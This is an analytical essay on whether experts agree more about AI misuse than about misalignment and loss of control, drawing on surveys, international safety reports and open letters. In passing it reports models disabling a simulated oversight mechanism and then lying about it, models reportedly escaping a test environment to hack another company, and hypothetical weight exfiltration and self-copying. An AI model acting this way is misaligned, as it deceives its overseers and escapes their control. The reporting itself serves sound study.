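# How far expert agreement on AI misuse exceeds expert agreement on AI misalignment

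## What is being compared when experts are said to agree more on misuse than on misalignment?

Over the past decade, researchers, campaigners and governments have collected expert opinion on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through questionnaires, open letters and long joint reports. People often summarize the results by saying that experts mostly agree that people will misuse AI and that AI already does harm, but are split on whether AI systems could one day escape human control. That may be right, but different writers separate these dangers differently, and "agree" can mean at least five things.

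The word "expert" covers several groups. The largest surveys go to people who publish at AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading venues the year before, and cautions that skill at AI research does not guarantee skill at forecasting. Safety specialists, who study how advanced systems might fail, are a different group, and some of them work for the companies that build the systems. Governments bring in policy and security professionals. The advisory panel of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence to which 96 experts contributed, included ministry officials, science advisers and a legal expert alongside computer scientists.

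### Five kinds of harm

*Misuse* is harm that people cause deliberately with AI as a tool, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write the emails for a fraud. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from very capable AI, adds the condition that the user must be acting against the developer's intent. Taken literally, that leaves out a government that builds a system to hurt people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the government-backed review, sets no such condition and defines malicious use as any use that intentionally causes harm.

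*Present harm* is harm that AI already does without anyone intending it, as when a chatbot gives false medical advice and somebody follows it. The lack of intent distinguishes it from misuse, plenty of which is also happening now. The expert literature has no settled place for this category. The 2025 review put unreliable output and bias under "malfunctions", together with loss of control, and put privacy among the risks to society at large. Adding up opinion on "malfunctions" in this sense therefore combines views on biased decisions with views on loss of control. A year later Bengio and colleagues left out bias and privacy to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

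*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not want. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Shah and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a system that *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent (though they interpret "knowingly" very broadly). They count unknowing harm as a mistake, such as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. So when a survey asks about "misalignment", one expert may think of the coin and another of a system that hides its plans, and their answers will not show which meaning they had in mind.

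*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. An example would be a system that copied itself to servers beyond its developers' reach and kept running after they tried to shut it down. This term's breadth also varies. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The international review's definition requires that systems operate outside *anyone's* control, with no clear way to regain it. A company that struggles for a week to correct a model has arguably lost control under the European definition, but its situation falls far short of the review's.

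Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. The coin agent was misaligned, but nobody lost control of anything. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it. They also distinguish a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens.

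*Structural risk* is harm from how AI changes society, such as concentrated power or inequality, which is neither misuse nor misalignment. For example, wages could fall as firms replace workers with AI, even if every system works as designed and every user behaves decently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the usual division into misuse and accidents covers only the last step in a chain of causes. They discussed the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Whether the death was a technical accident or a structural harm depends on how far back in the chain of causes one looks. Zwetsloot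 and Dafoe suggest calling a cause structural if changing one person's behavior would not have reduced the risk much.

### Cases that fit two categories

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas of risk overlap and leave gaps. They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. More familiar risks are just as hard to classify.

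*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 consensus statement from London in which experts warned that AI's growing ability at tasks such as pathogen design lowers the expertise a person needs for biological misuse. That warning concerns people who misuse AI, but the same ability would also be dangerous in a misaligned system, even with no terrorist involved. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who had 272 experts judge 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concede that an AI-assisted bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of their categories.

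Authoritarian surveillance is misuse, since a ruler deliberately turns the tool on a population, but it is also structural, since it concentrates power. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the extreme case of a future AI that outdoes humans at practically all intellectual work. Nobody could use such a system to set up a dictatorship unless it did what its operators wanted. Reducing misalignment could therefore make catastrophic misuse easier. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly do this, although techniques that do not are possible in principle. If they are right, an expert's opinions on misuse and misalignment are not independent, because someone who is confident that AI will obey its users has a reason to worry little about misalignment and a good deal about misuse.

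A chatbot's ability to persuade can fall under almost any category of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals using AI-written messages to talk people out of their money, which is misuse. Companion apps that developers have tuned to keep users engaged can foster unintended psychological dependence, which is a present harm. Manipulative content in bulk could erode public trust in information, which is a structural effect, and in a loss-of-control scenario, the ability to persuade could help a system evade oversight. Bengio and colleagues placed the whole subject under malicious use, while noting that much of the evidence also bears on the other risks. An expert who mainly fears emotional dependence can therefore easily be counted as worried about misuse.

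### What "agree" can mean

The most common measure is the endorsement share, the percentage of respondents who say a scenario deserves at least a given level of concern. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The researchers note that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons.

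Ranking works differently, because choosing one risk leaves fewer votes for the others. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to name three top concerns out of 24. If everyone uses all three votes, the average risk is chosen by 3/24 of the experts, or 12.5%, however worried they are. A low share means that experts put other risks first, and they may still be worried about this one.

Experts may also agree or disagree on a probability. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Two people who both answer 5% agree on the probability, but if only one of them finds that risk tolerable, they will give different answers when asked how concerned they are.

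Experts can also be compared on severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if it happened. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and describe the probability of loss of control as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme. A skeptic who thinks loss of control will never happen can still agree with an alarmed colleague about how bad it would be. Risks can also rank differently by severity than by concern. Among the experts Saeri and colleagues consulted, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth as a top concern and twentieth by severity.

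Finally, experts may want the same action for different reasons. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. The question's examples of such research included work on long-term existential risks and, in one of its two versions, work on biased models, so agreement doesn't show which harm a respondent feared. Experts who signed the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI development also had different concerns. In the interview study *Why They're Worried* (2023), one signatory, Barto, feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics, while another, Vardi, was troubled by algorithms that show people whatever maximizes profit. Experts can also think a problem is important without wanting more work on it. In the same survey by Grace and colleagues, 54% called the alignment problem (getting AI to do what people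 want and not merely what they literally ask for) very important or among the most important in the field, yet respondents did not generally rate work on it as more valuable than work on other AI problems.

### Low endorsement and disagreement

A small endorsement share looks like a lack of agreement. It can be the opposite, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a share p of experts endorses a statement, such as "this deserves substantial concern", and the others do not. Pick two experts at random. Both endorse it with probability p², and both decline with probability (1−p)². The chance that they give the same answer is the sum:

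p² + (1−p)²

If p is the share of experts who are concerned, the chance that two randomly chosen experts agree is p² + (1 − p)². This is about 0.76 for p = 0.86, 0.82 for p = 0.1, and 0.5, its lowest possible value, for p = 0.5. A group in which 10% of experts are concerned therefore agrees more than a group in which 86% are, but what most of its members agree on is that there is little to worry about.

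A limitation of the formula is that it sorts answers into only two groups, so the result depends on where the line between them is drawn. Someone who ticks "extreme" is counted as agreeing with someone who ticks "substantial", while someone who ticks "substantial" is counted as disagreeing with someone who ticks the next box down.

*The gap* is the endorsement share (or rated probability) for a misuse or present-harm item minus that for a misalignment item. If 86% of experts are concerned about some form of misuse and 50% about some form of misalignment, the gap is 36 percentage points. A positive gap does not by itself show that experts agree more on misuse. Write p for the misuse share and q for the misalignment share, and subtract one chance of agreement from the other. The difference comes to

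2(p − q)(p + q − 1)

When the misuse share is larger than the misalignment share, two random experts are more likely to agree about misuse only if the two shares add up to more than 100%. With shares of 86% and 50%, they are 26 points more likely to agree about misuse. If the misalignment share were 10%, the gap between the shares would grow to 76 points, but the shares would add up to only 96%, and the experts would be 6 points more likely to agree about misalignment. The claim that experts are split on misalignment therefore needs a share near one half. A share near zero would instead support the claim that experts have looked at misalignment and mostly dismissed it.

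A gap in expert agreement is more informative when it comes from a *matched comparison*, in which the same people answer about both risks, on the same scale and at similar severity. Even figures from a single survey can be unmatched. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a median probability of 5% to extremely bad long-run outcomes from AI, such as human extinction. This is not comparable to the 86% for false information, because the 86% is a share of respondents and widespread deepfakes would be far less severe than extinction. Experts might well be just as divided about a misuse risk that led to extinction. Saeri and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison by using one severity scale for all 24 risks. However, each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so the people who judged weapons and cyberattacks were not necessarily the people who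 judged misalignment.

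## What does the International AI Safety Report say experts agree on?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, one group of people covers both misuse and loss of control, which makes the report a natural place to compare agreement on the two. It gives no percentages, so readers have to infer the level of agreement among its contributors from phrases such as "broad consensus", "some experts" and "remains unclear".

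### Who writes the report

World leaders asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The UK government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to a press release from Bengio's office, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out between the full editions because one report a year could not keep up with the field, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The *Second key update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

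The first edition had 96 contributors and the second had more than 100, but most of them did not write the text. The writing team for *International AI Safety Report 2026* had a little over 30 members. Governments choose the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts. For the first edition, 30 countries, the United Nations (UN), the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person. The United States dropped out for the second edition, leaving 29 countries, according to Bengio's announcement of the 2026 edition.

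In 2026, outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, senior academic advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a full draft. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility.

Both editions report disagreement in the running text, usually as "some experts argue", with citations but no count of how many experts hold each view. Neither table of contents lists a section for dissenting statements. In the 2025 edition, the contributors say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, though the 2025 version omits "necessarily".

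### The wording, side by side

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content used for crime or abuse | Reliable statistics on frequency "are still lacking" | "Little expert consensus" on how common some abuses are |
| Manipulation of opinion | "No scientific consensus on the expected impact" | Evidence on real-world effectiveness "remains limited" |
| Cyberattacks | "Growing but currently limited risks" | "Strong evidence" of use by criminals and states; effect on overall scale and severity "remains uncertain" |
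| Biological and chemical weapons | Real-world impact "remains unclear" | "Substantial uncertainty" about the effect on overall risk |
| Loss of control, current systems | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | They lack the capabilities (no mention of consensus) |
| Loss of control, future systems | Expert opinion on likelihood "varies greatly" | Expert opinion on likelihood "varies greatly" |

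The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes a consensus about loss of control and a lack of consensus about manipulation, so the table doesn't fit the summary that experts agree about misuse and are split on loss of control. This is because the phrases in the table refer to different questions: whether something happens now, how much harm it does, and how likely it is in future.

### Malicious use

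Nobody quoted in either edition doubts that people use AI to make fake content for crime. The 2025 edition lists scams and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms "already well established". It was unclear how common these harms were, because most of the evidence came from individual incidents and embarrassed victims often keep quiet. The 2026 edition has somewhat better data, including a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. But it also reports "little expert consensus" about the prevalence of extortion, sabotage and child sexual abuse material in schools. The matching passage in the 2025 edition mentioned only gaps in the evidence. The new phrase probably doesn't reflect a new dispute, because the passage describes missing statistics and no opposing camps.

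Experts were divided on manipulation. Some researchers cited in the 2025 edition thought that better fake content would matter little, because the hard part of a propaganda campaign is getting people to see it. The evidence could not settle the question, since only eight of the 99 fake news studies in one review had tried to measure its direct effects. The 2026 edition no longer includes the sentence about "no scientific consensus" in its key points. It reports there that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, but that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of changing minds may limit the effect.

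The International AI Safety Report's assessment of cyberattacks changed the most. In January 2025, it said attackers were "beginning" to use general-purpose AI and state-backed groups were exploring it. A year later, the next edition reported strong evidence that both criminals and states were actively using it. In November 2025, one AI developer had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The new edition still could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent overall, since a rise in recorded attacks might just reflect better detection. Both editions left open whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

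Biological weapons are the misuse risk closest in severity to loss of control, and both editions of the report hedge heavily about them. In OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, evaluators preferred the model's plans for producing biological weapons to plans by experts with a PhD 72% of the time. But nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's help, so the report called the credibility of the risk "an area of substantial debate". The 2026 edition cites one newer study in which AI substantially helped people with harmless stand-in tasks, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. Several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice. Some experts replied that getting the materials and carrying out the procedures would still be very hard. Others disagreed about whether AI mainly helps novices or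 people who already have the skills.

### Loss of control

The 2025 International AI Safety Report described broad consensus that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but no consensus on how likely a loss of control was in the next several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe.

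Experts largely agreed that the systems of late 2024 could not escape human control. That counts as much as any other agreement, but describing experts as "split on loss of control" leaves it out. If, for illustration, 5% of experts had thought those systems could escape control, two experts picked at random would have given the same answer about 90% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Few questions about misuse would produce more agreement.

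But this kind of agreement goes out of date. The 2025 text was finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication, Bengio added a note about OpenAI's new o3 model, which had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach until recently. He listed loss of control among the risks for which this mattered.

The 2026 edition, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, repeats that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but it no longer attributes this to a consensus and adds that the systems are improving in relevant areas. In one laboratory test, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, although they still reliably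 failed at long ones. Neither edition covers expert opinion on systems released since December 2025.

The wording on future systems changed too. The 2025 report described three groups of experts, while the later report describes two: those who consider loss of control implausible, and those who consider it likely enough to merit attention given its severity. The second group is broad enough to include the experts who thought it "likely to occur", whom the later report no longer lists separately, so the new wording doesn't show that experts became less worried.

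The question also changed between editions. The 2025 edition's summary covered the next several years, while the 2026 text gives no period, which should make it easier to call the scenario likely. But the 2026 chapter covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, whereas in 2025 it was enough that there was no clear path to regaining it. The stricter 2026 definition should make the scenario seem less likely. Because these changes have opposite effects, comparing the two texts can't show which way opinion moved.

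Both reports try to explain the disagreement. The 2025 International AI Safety Report attributes it partly to the difficulty of extrapolating from the evidence. It also states that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will gain the necessary capabilities within several years, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. Two experts could both accept that judgment and still disagree because they expect different rates of progress.

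The 2026 International AI Safety Report names three sources of disagreement: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them. Some skeptics think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time.

### Harms that have happened and harms that have not

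The key findings of the 2025 edition group risks by the strength of the evidence rather than by misuse and misalignment. The established harms include scams and abusive imagery, which are misuse, as well as biased and unreliable output. Evidence was only "gradually emerging" for the second group: large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The report says experts disagreed about this whole group. Some thought such risks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

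The 2025 International AI Safety Report's summary grouped hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together as risks that were not yet established. The 2026 report counted cybersecurity among the risks with "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence on risks from future capabilities still came from modeling, laboratory studies and theory. Much of the apparent agreement on misuse is agreement that certain things have already happened, and there have been many such cases of misuse but none of loss of control.

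That does not explain the whole difference. The 2025 report also called the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" relative to a number of other risks. Skeptics about biological misuse mostly say that practical barriers remain high, whereas some skeptics about loss of control say that AI will never have the necessary capabilities. This suggests that experts disagree more about loss of control even when it is compared with another catastrophe that has not happened.

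### The Singapore Consensus

Three months after the first edition, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research on AI safety. They came from governments, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and universities in China, the United States and elsewhere. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. Aiming to record "points of broad consensus", a committee of eight drafted the document, sent it to all the participants and revised it over several rounds of comments.

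Song and colleagues build on the 2025 report and treat the likelihood of loss of control as an open question. They say the main goal of risk assessment is to understand how severe and how likely a potential harm is, and they list loss of control among the risks that need assessing. People can endorse that program whether they think the chance of loss of control is tiny or large.

The agenda also includes tests of whether systems have dangerous capabilities and tend to use them, and a chapter on "control", which Song and colleagues use to mean monitoring an AI system after its release and intervening where needed. The chapter also covers monitoring the wider network of AI systems and research on making society more resilient. The participants did agree on research that would help to prevent a loss of control, but much of it would also help against misuse. For example, one safety technique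 that Song and colleagues mention is a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. A participant could support nearly all of the control research out of worry about terrorists, but that worry is a weaker reason to support the section on assessing loss of control.

The Singapore document is also weak independent evidence of what experts think. Half of its planning committee had worked on the January 2025 report: Bengio as chair, and Dawn Song, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers. And the conference presumably drew people who already thought AI safety mattered.

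The same overlap affects a newer UN assessment, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026). Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as warning that science offers no guarantee against a catastrophe caused by AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He treats the two dangers alike only in saying that neither can be ruled out, which is compatible with very different views of how likely each one is.

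### Drafted consensus as a measure of the gap

These documents don't report how many experts hold each view, which limits their use as a measure of agreement. "Varies greatly" would be a fair description if experts were split into three equal camps on loss of control. Two experts picked at random would then agree only a third of the time. The phrase would also be defensible if 90% considered loss of control implausible and the other two camps had 5% each, in which case two random experts would agree about 82% of the time. It could therefore describe either a deep split or a near-consensus with some vocal dissenters.

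A drafted text also records what its writers were willing to publish together, which can differ from what each of them believes. Every camp can accept the sentence "Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely", and strong opinions on either side may appear only as "some". Given the disclaimers, contributors do not even commit themselves to particular sentences, unlike the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The contributors are also not a sample of any larger group, because governments picked the panel and the organizers needed specialists for each chapter.

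Changes between editions are especially hard to interpret. A phrase may have changed because experts learned something, the scope narrowed, or a different person wrote the paragraph. Daniel Privitera was the lead writer of the first edition, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the second.

There is still a good case for taking the wording seriously. The contributors had months to look at the evidence, while someone filling in a questionnaire may spend seconds on an item. They also held a wide range of views. The senior advisers to both editions included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of such warnings. If a text that passed through that group says flatly that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, serious dissent on the point is probably rare. The writers also distinguished current systems from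 future ones, which a single survey question about "concern" does not do.

The report is therefore decent evidence that experts agree more about misuse than about misalignment. Both editions present loss of control as more contested than the main forms of misuse, and one explicit comparison does too. But the report is very poor evidence of how much more experts agree, because that gap is a difference between two percentages and it gives neither.

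## What do lists of signatories show?

Open letters have named signatories who can be counted, which the *International AI Safety Report* lacks. Since 2015, AI researchers and others have signed several prominent letters, some about misuse and some about loss of control or extinction. The totals alone may not show which concern has more expert support.

### The main statements

The oldest is the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The signers wanted a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. The danger they described was misuse, despite the word "control", because they expected such weapons to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would use them as designed.

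Two texts deal with narrower kinds of misuse. In *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), signers asked governments to punish people who knowingly make or spread harmful deepfakes (realistic fake voices, images or videos) and to hold software makers liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around. In *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), scientists who use AI to design proteins pledged, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous molecules. They also wrote that the benefits of current protein-design tools "far outweigh the potential for harm", so signing this pledge does not indicate great alarm.

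Four statements, including the three described here, concern loss of control or extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, is a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on AI that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks, at least until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be built "safely and controllably".

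The newest statement is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that progress. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

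The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers both misuse and misalignment. Its signers want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and things that people must never do with it. They mention engineered pandemics, disinformation, and the growing difficulty of keeping advanced systems under human control.

The table uses the counts on the statements' own pages.

| Statement | Date | Subject | Signatories | Misuse or loss of control in the text |
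|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter | July 2015 | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | 34,378 AI and robotics researchers and others | Misuse |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | 31,810, open to the public | Both, if propaganda counts as misuse; also job losses |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | No total shown; AI scientists and other notable figures | Neither |
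| Deepfake letter | February 2024 | Laws against harmful deepfakes | 1,655, open to the public | Misuse |
| Protein-design pledge | March 2024 | Responsible use of AI in protein design | 186 scientists (April 2025) | Misuse |
| Red lines call | September 2025 | International limits on AI's uses and behavior | More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations | Both |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Conditional ban on superintelligence | 71,390, open to the public | Loss of control; also extinction and national security |
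| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Loss of control |

The pause letter is hard to classify as a warning about misuse or misalignment because its signers asked whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda", without saying who would direct the machines.

Some of the counts are also less certain than they look. The 71,390 signatures on the superintelligence statement include 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the Future of Life Institute has displayed 134,015 signatures for the same statement elsewhere on its website. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day and 1,324 within a week, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

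### Why the counts cannot be subtracted

Signature counts cannot measure the gap between agreement on misuse and agreement on misalignment, because they do not show what share of the people who considered signing did so. The counts also point in different directions. The weapons letter has 2,568 more signatures than the pause letter, which might suggest that more people worry about misuse, but the superintelligence statement has 69,735 more than the deepfake letter, which suggests that more people worry about misalignment.

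The protein-design pledge shows how misleading this can be. It has by far the fewest individual signatures of the statements with an exact count. But its signers lead research teams, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, and their field is small. They could easily be a larger share of the people eligible to sign than the 34,378 signers of the weapons letter, which anyone could sign. Most of those 34,378 were probably not AI experts. In an earlier count reproduced by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015), 2,981 of 20,171 signers, or 15%, were AI or robotics researchers.

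If we know a company's headcount, we can calculate what share of its staff signed a letter. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that its board resign. That is 91%, which leaves little doubt about what the staff wanted. *Pacing the Frontier* had 330 signers from OpenAI on the first day, according to a copy of the list posted online by akrolsmir (2026). That would be 43% of the 2023 headcount, but OpenAI is much larger now. If it had 5,000 employees by July 2026 (a number chosen only for illustration), the share would be about 7%.

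Even that 7% would be only the lowest possible share of employees who agree with the statement, which is the share if everyone who didn't sign disagrees. The highest possible share is 100%, because all the others might agree but have missed the letter, been too busy or preferred not to sign letters. In general, if s people out of N sign a statement, and all of them mean it, the share who agree is between s/N and 1.

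The uncertainty gets worse when two lists are compared. Suppose that s₁ people from the same group of N sign a misuse letter and s₂ sign a loss-of-control letter. The gap could then be anything from

s₁/N − 1 to 1 − s₂/N

Two letters from 2026 come unusually close to this situation because employees of Google and OpenAI signed both. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* describes the first, which urged the two companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures in late February, and the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later put the number at over a thousand. The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 521 signatures from people at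 the same two companies by the end of its first day.

The misuse letter has twice as many signatures, but the lists rule out almost none of the possible gaps in agreement. If 10,000 employees of the two companies could have signed, then at least 10% of them agree with the first letter and at least 5% with the second, so the gap could be anything from −90 to +95 percentage points.

The two letters also asked for different things from different people. Signers of the first pressed their own employers to refuse a government's demands. Signers of the second made a request that, Stan reported, OpenAI had officially endorsed, which presumably made it more comfortable to sign. The second letter also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's systems, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest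 AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That timing may have had a large effect on the number of signatures.

Organizers find signers through people they know. The protein-design pledge grew out of a summit at the Institute for Protein Design in October 2023, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, 533 worked at Anthropic and 191 at Google, according to akrolsmir's copy. Word may have spread better at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several other founders signed, so the difference doesn't show that its staff were more worried than Google's.

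The organizations behind the two kinds of statement also overlap. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, also supported the deepfake letter, according to Verdict's *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats*. The Decoder reported that the nonprofit Encode helped organize *Pacing the Frontier*. Encode also signed the red lines call. The lists on misuse and the lists on loss of control therefore partly reflect whom the same few organizations could reach, so they are not independent samples from two camps of experts.

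Refusals are almost impossible to identify from a list of signatories. A name may be missing because the person disagreed, never saw the text, or shared the worry but disliked the proposed remedy. GeekWire reported that researchers from Google DeepMind were not among the early signers of the protein-design pledge. By April 2025, the list included at least two, so their early absence was not a lasting refusal by everyone there.

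eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had backed the extinction statement but not the red lines call. It pointed out that the red lines call, unlike the earlier statement, was a demand for binding regulation. If that was the reason, their absence shows what they think of regulation and not how they rate the risks.

Dissent becomes visible only when someone organizes a rival list. BCS, the professional body for computing in the United Kingdom, organized one in July 2023. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said that the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe" in a future of "evil robot overlords", Fortune (2023) reported. His conclusion has the same flaw as the ones he was arguing against, because the letter showed only what its signers believed, and nobody knows what fraction of the tech community they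 were.

People also had different reasons for signing texts other than the pause letter. The organizers of the deepfake letter acknowledge this on its page, and the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* illustrate it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that new models were increasing the consequences of both "misuse and misalignment". Dawn Song of Meta began with AI agents that find weaknesses in software and could enable cyberattacks at scale. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to build AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Each counts as one signature on a statement about losing control. Only 76 of the 1,171 signers left a comment, so the others' reasons are mostly unknown.

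The coalition behind the superintelligence statement is broader still. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release, quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that AI must be incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains in it about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising. Neither is a good example of an expert who worries about loss of control instead of misuse.

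### Putting the extinction sentence to other people

Signers of the Center for AI Safety's statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording does not specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to engineer a pandemic can sign it as readily as someone who fears a misaligned system.

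The organizers probably had misalignment mainly in mind. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks and contrasted these with the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. But the signers endorsed only the one-sentence statement, not his explanation of it. They included Andrew Barto, a reinforcement-learning pioneer who had signed the pause letter and feared AI propaganda. He may have worried about misaligned AI as well, but we can't tell from his signature.

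The sentence also gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both reasonably sign it.

Pollsters later put the same sentence to people who had not volunteered to sign it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of two such polls. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. In 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association polled 273 undergraduates, and about 40% agreed. If both were random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points, so the 30-point difference must have come mostly from other things, such as who answered, when they answered and how each survey was run.

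Kestin and Soares themselves surveyed a third group about the sentence, at a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he coauthored. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. Agreement with the sentence rose from 93% to 96%.

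The same survey shows that people can interpret the sentence differently and agree with it without thinking that disaster is likely. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 put the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 40% or more, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. Since 93% agreed with the sentence, at least 36% of the group must have agreed with it while giving a probability below 40%.

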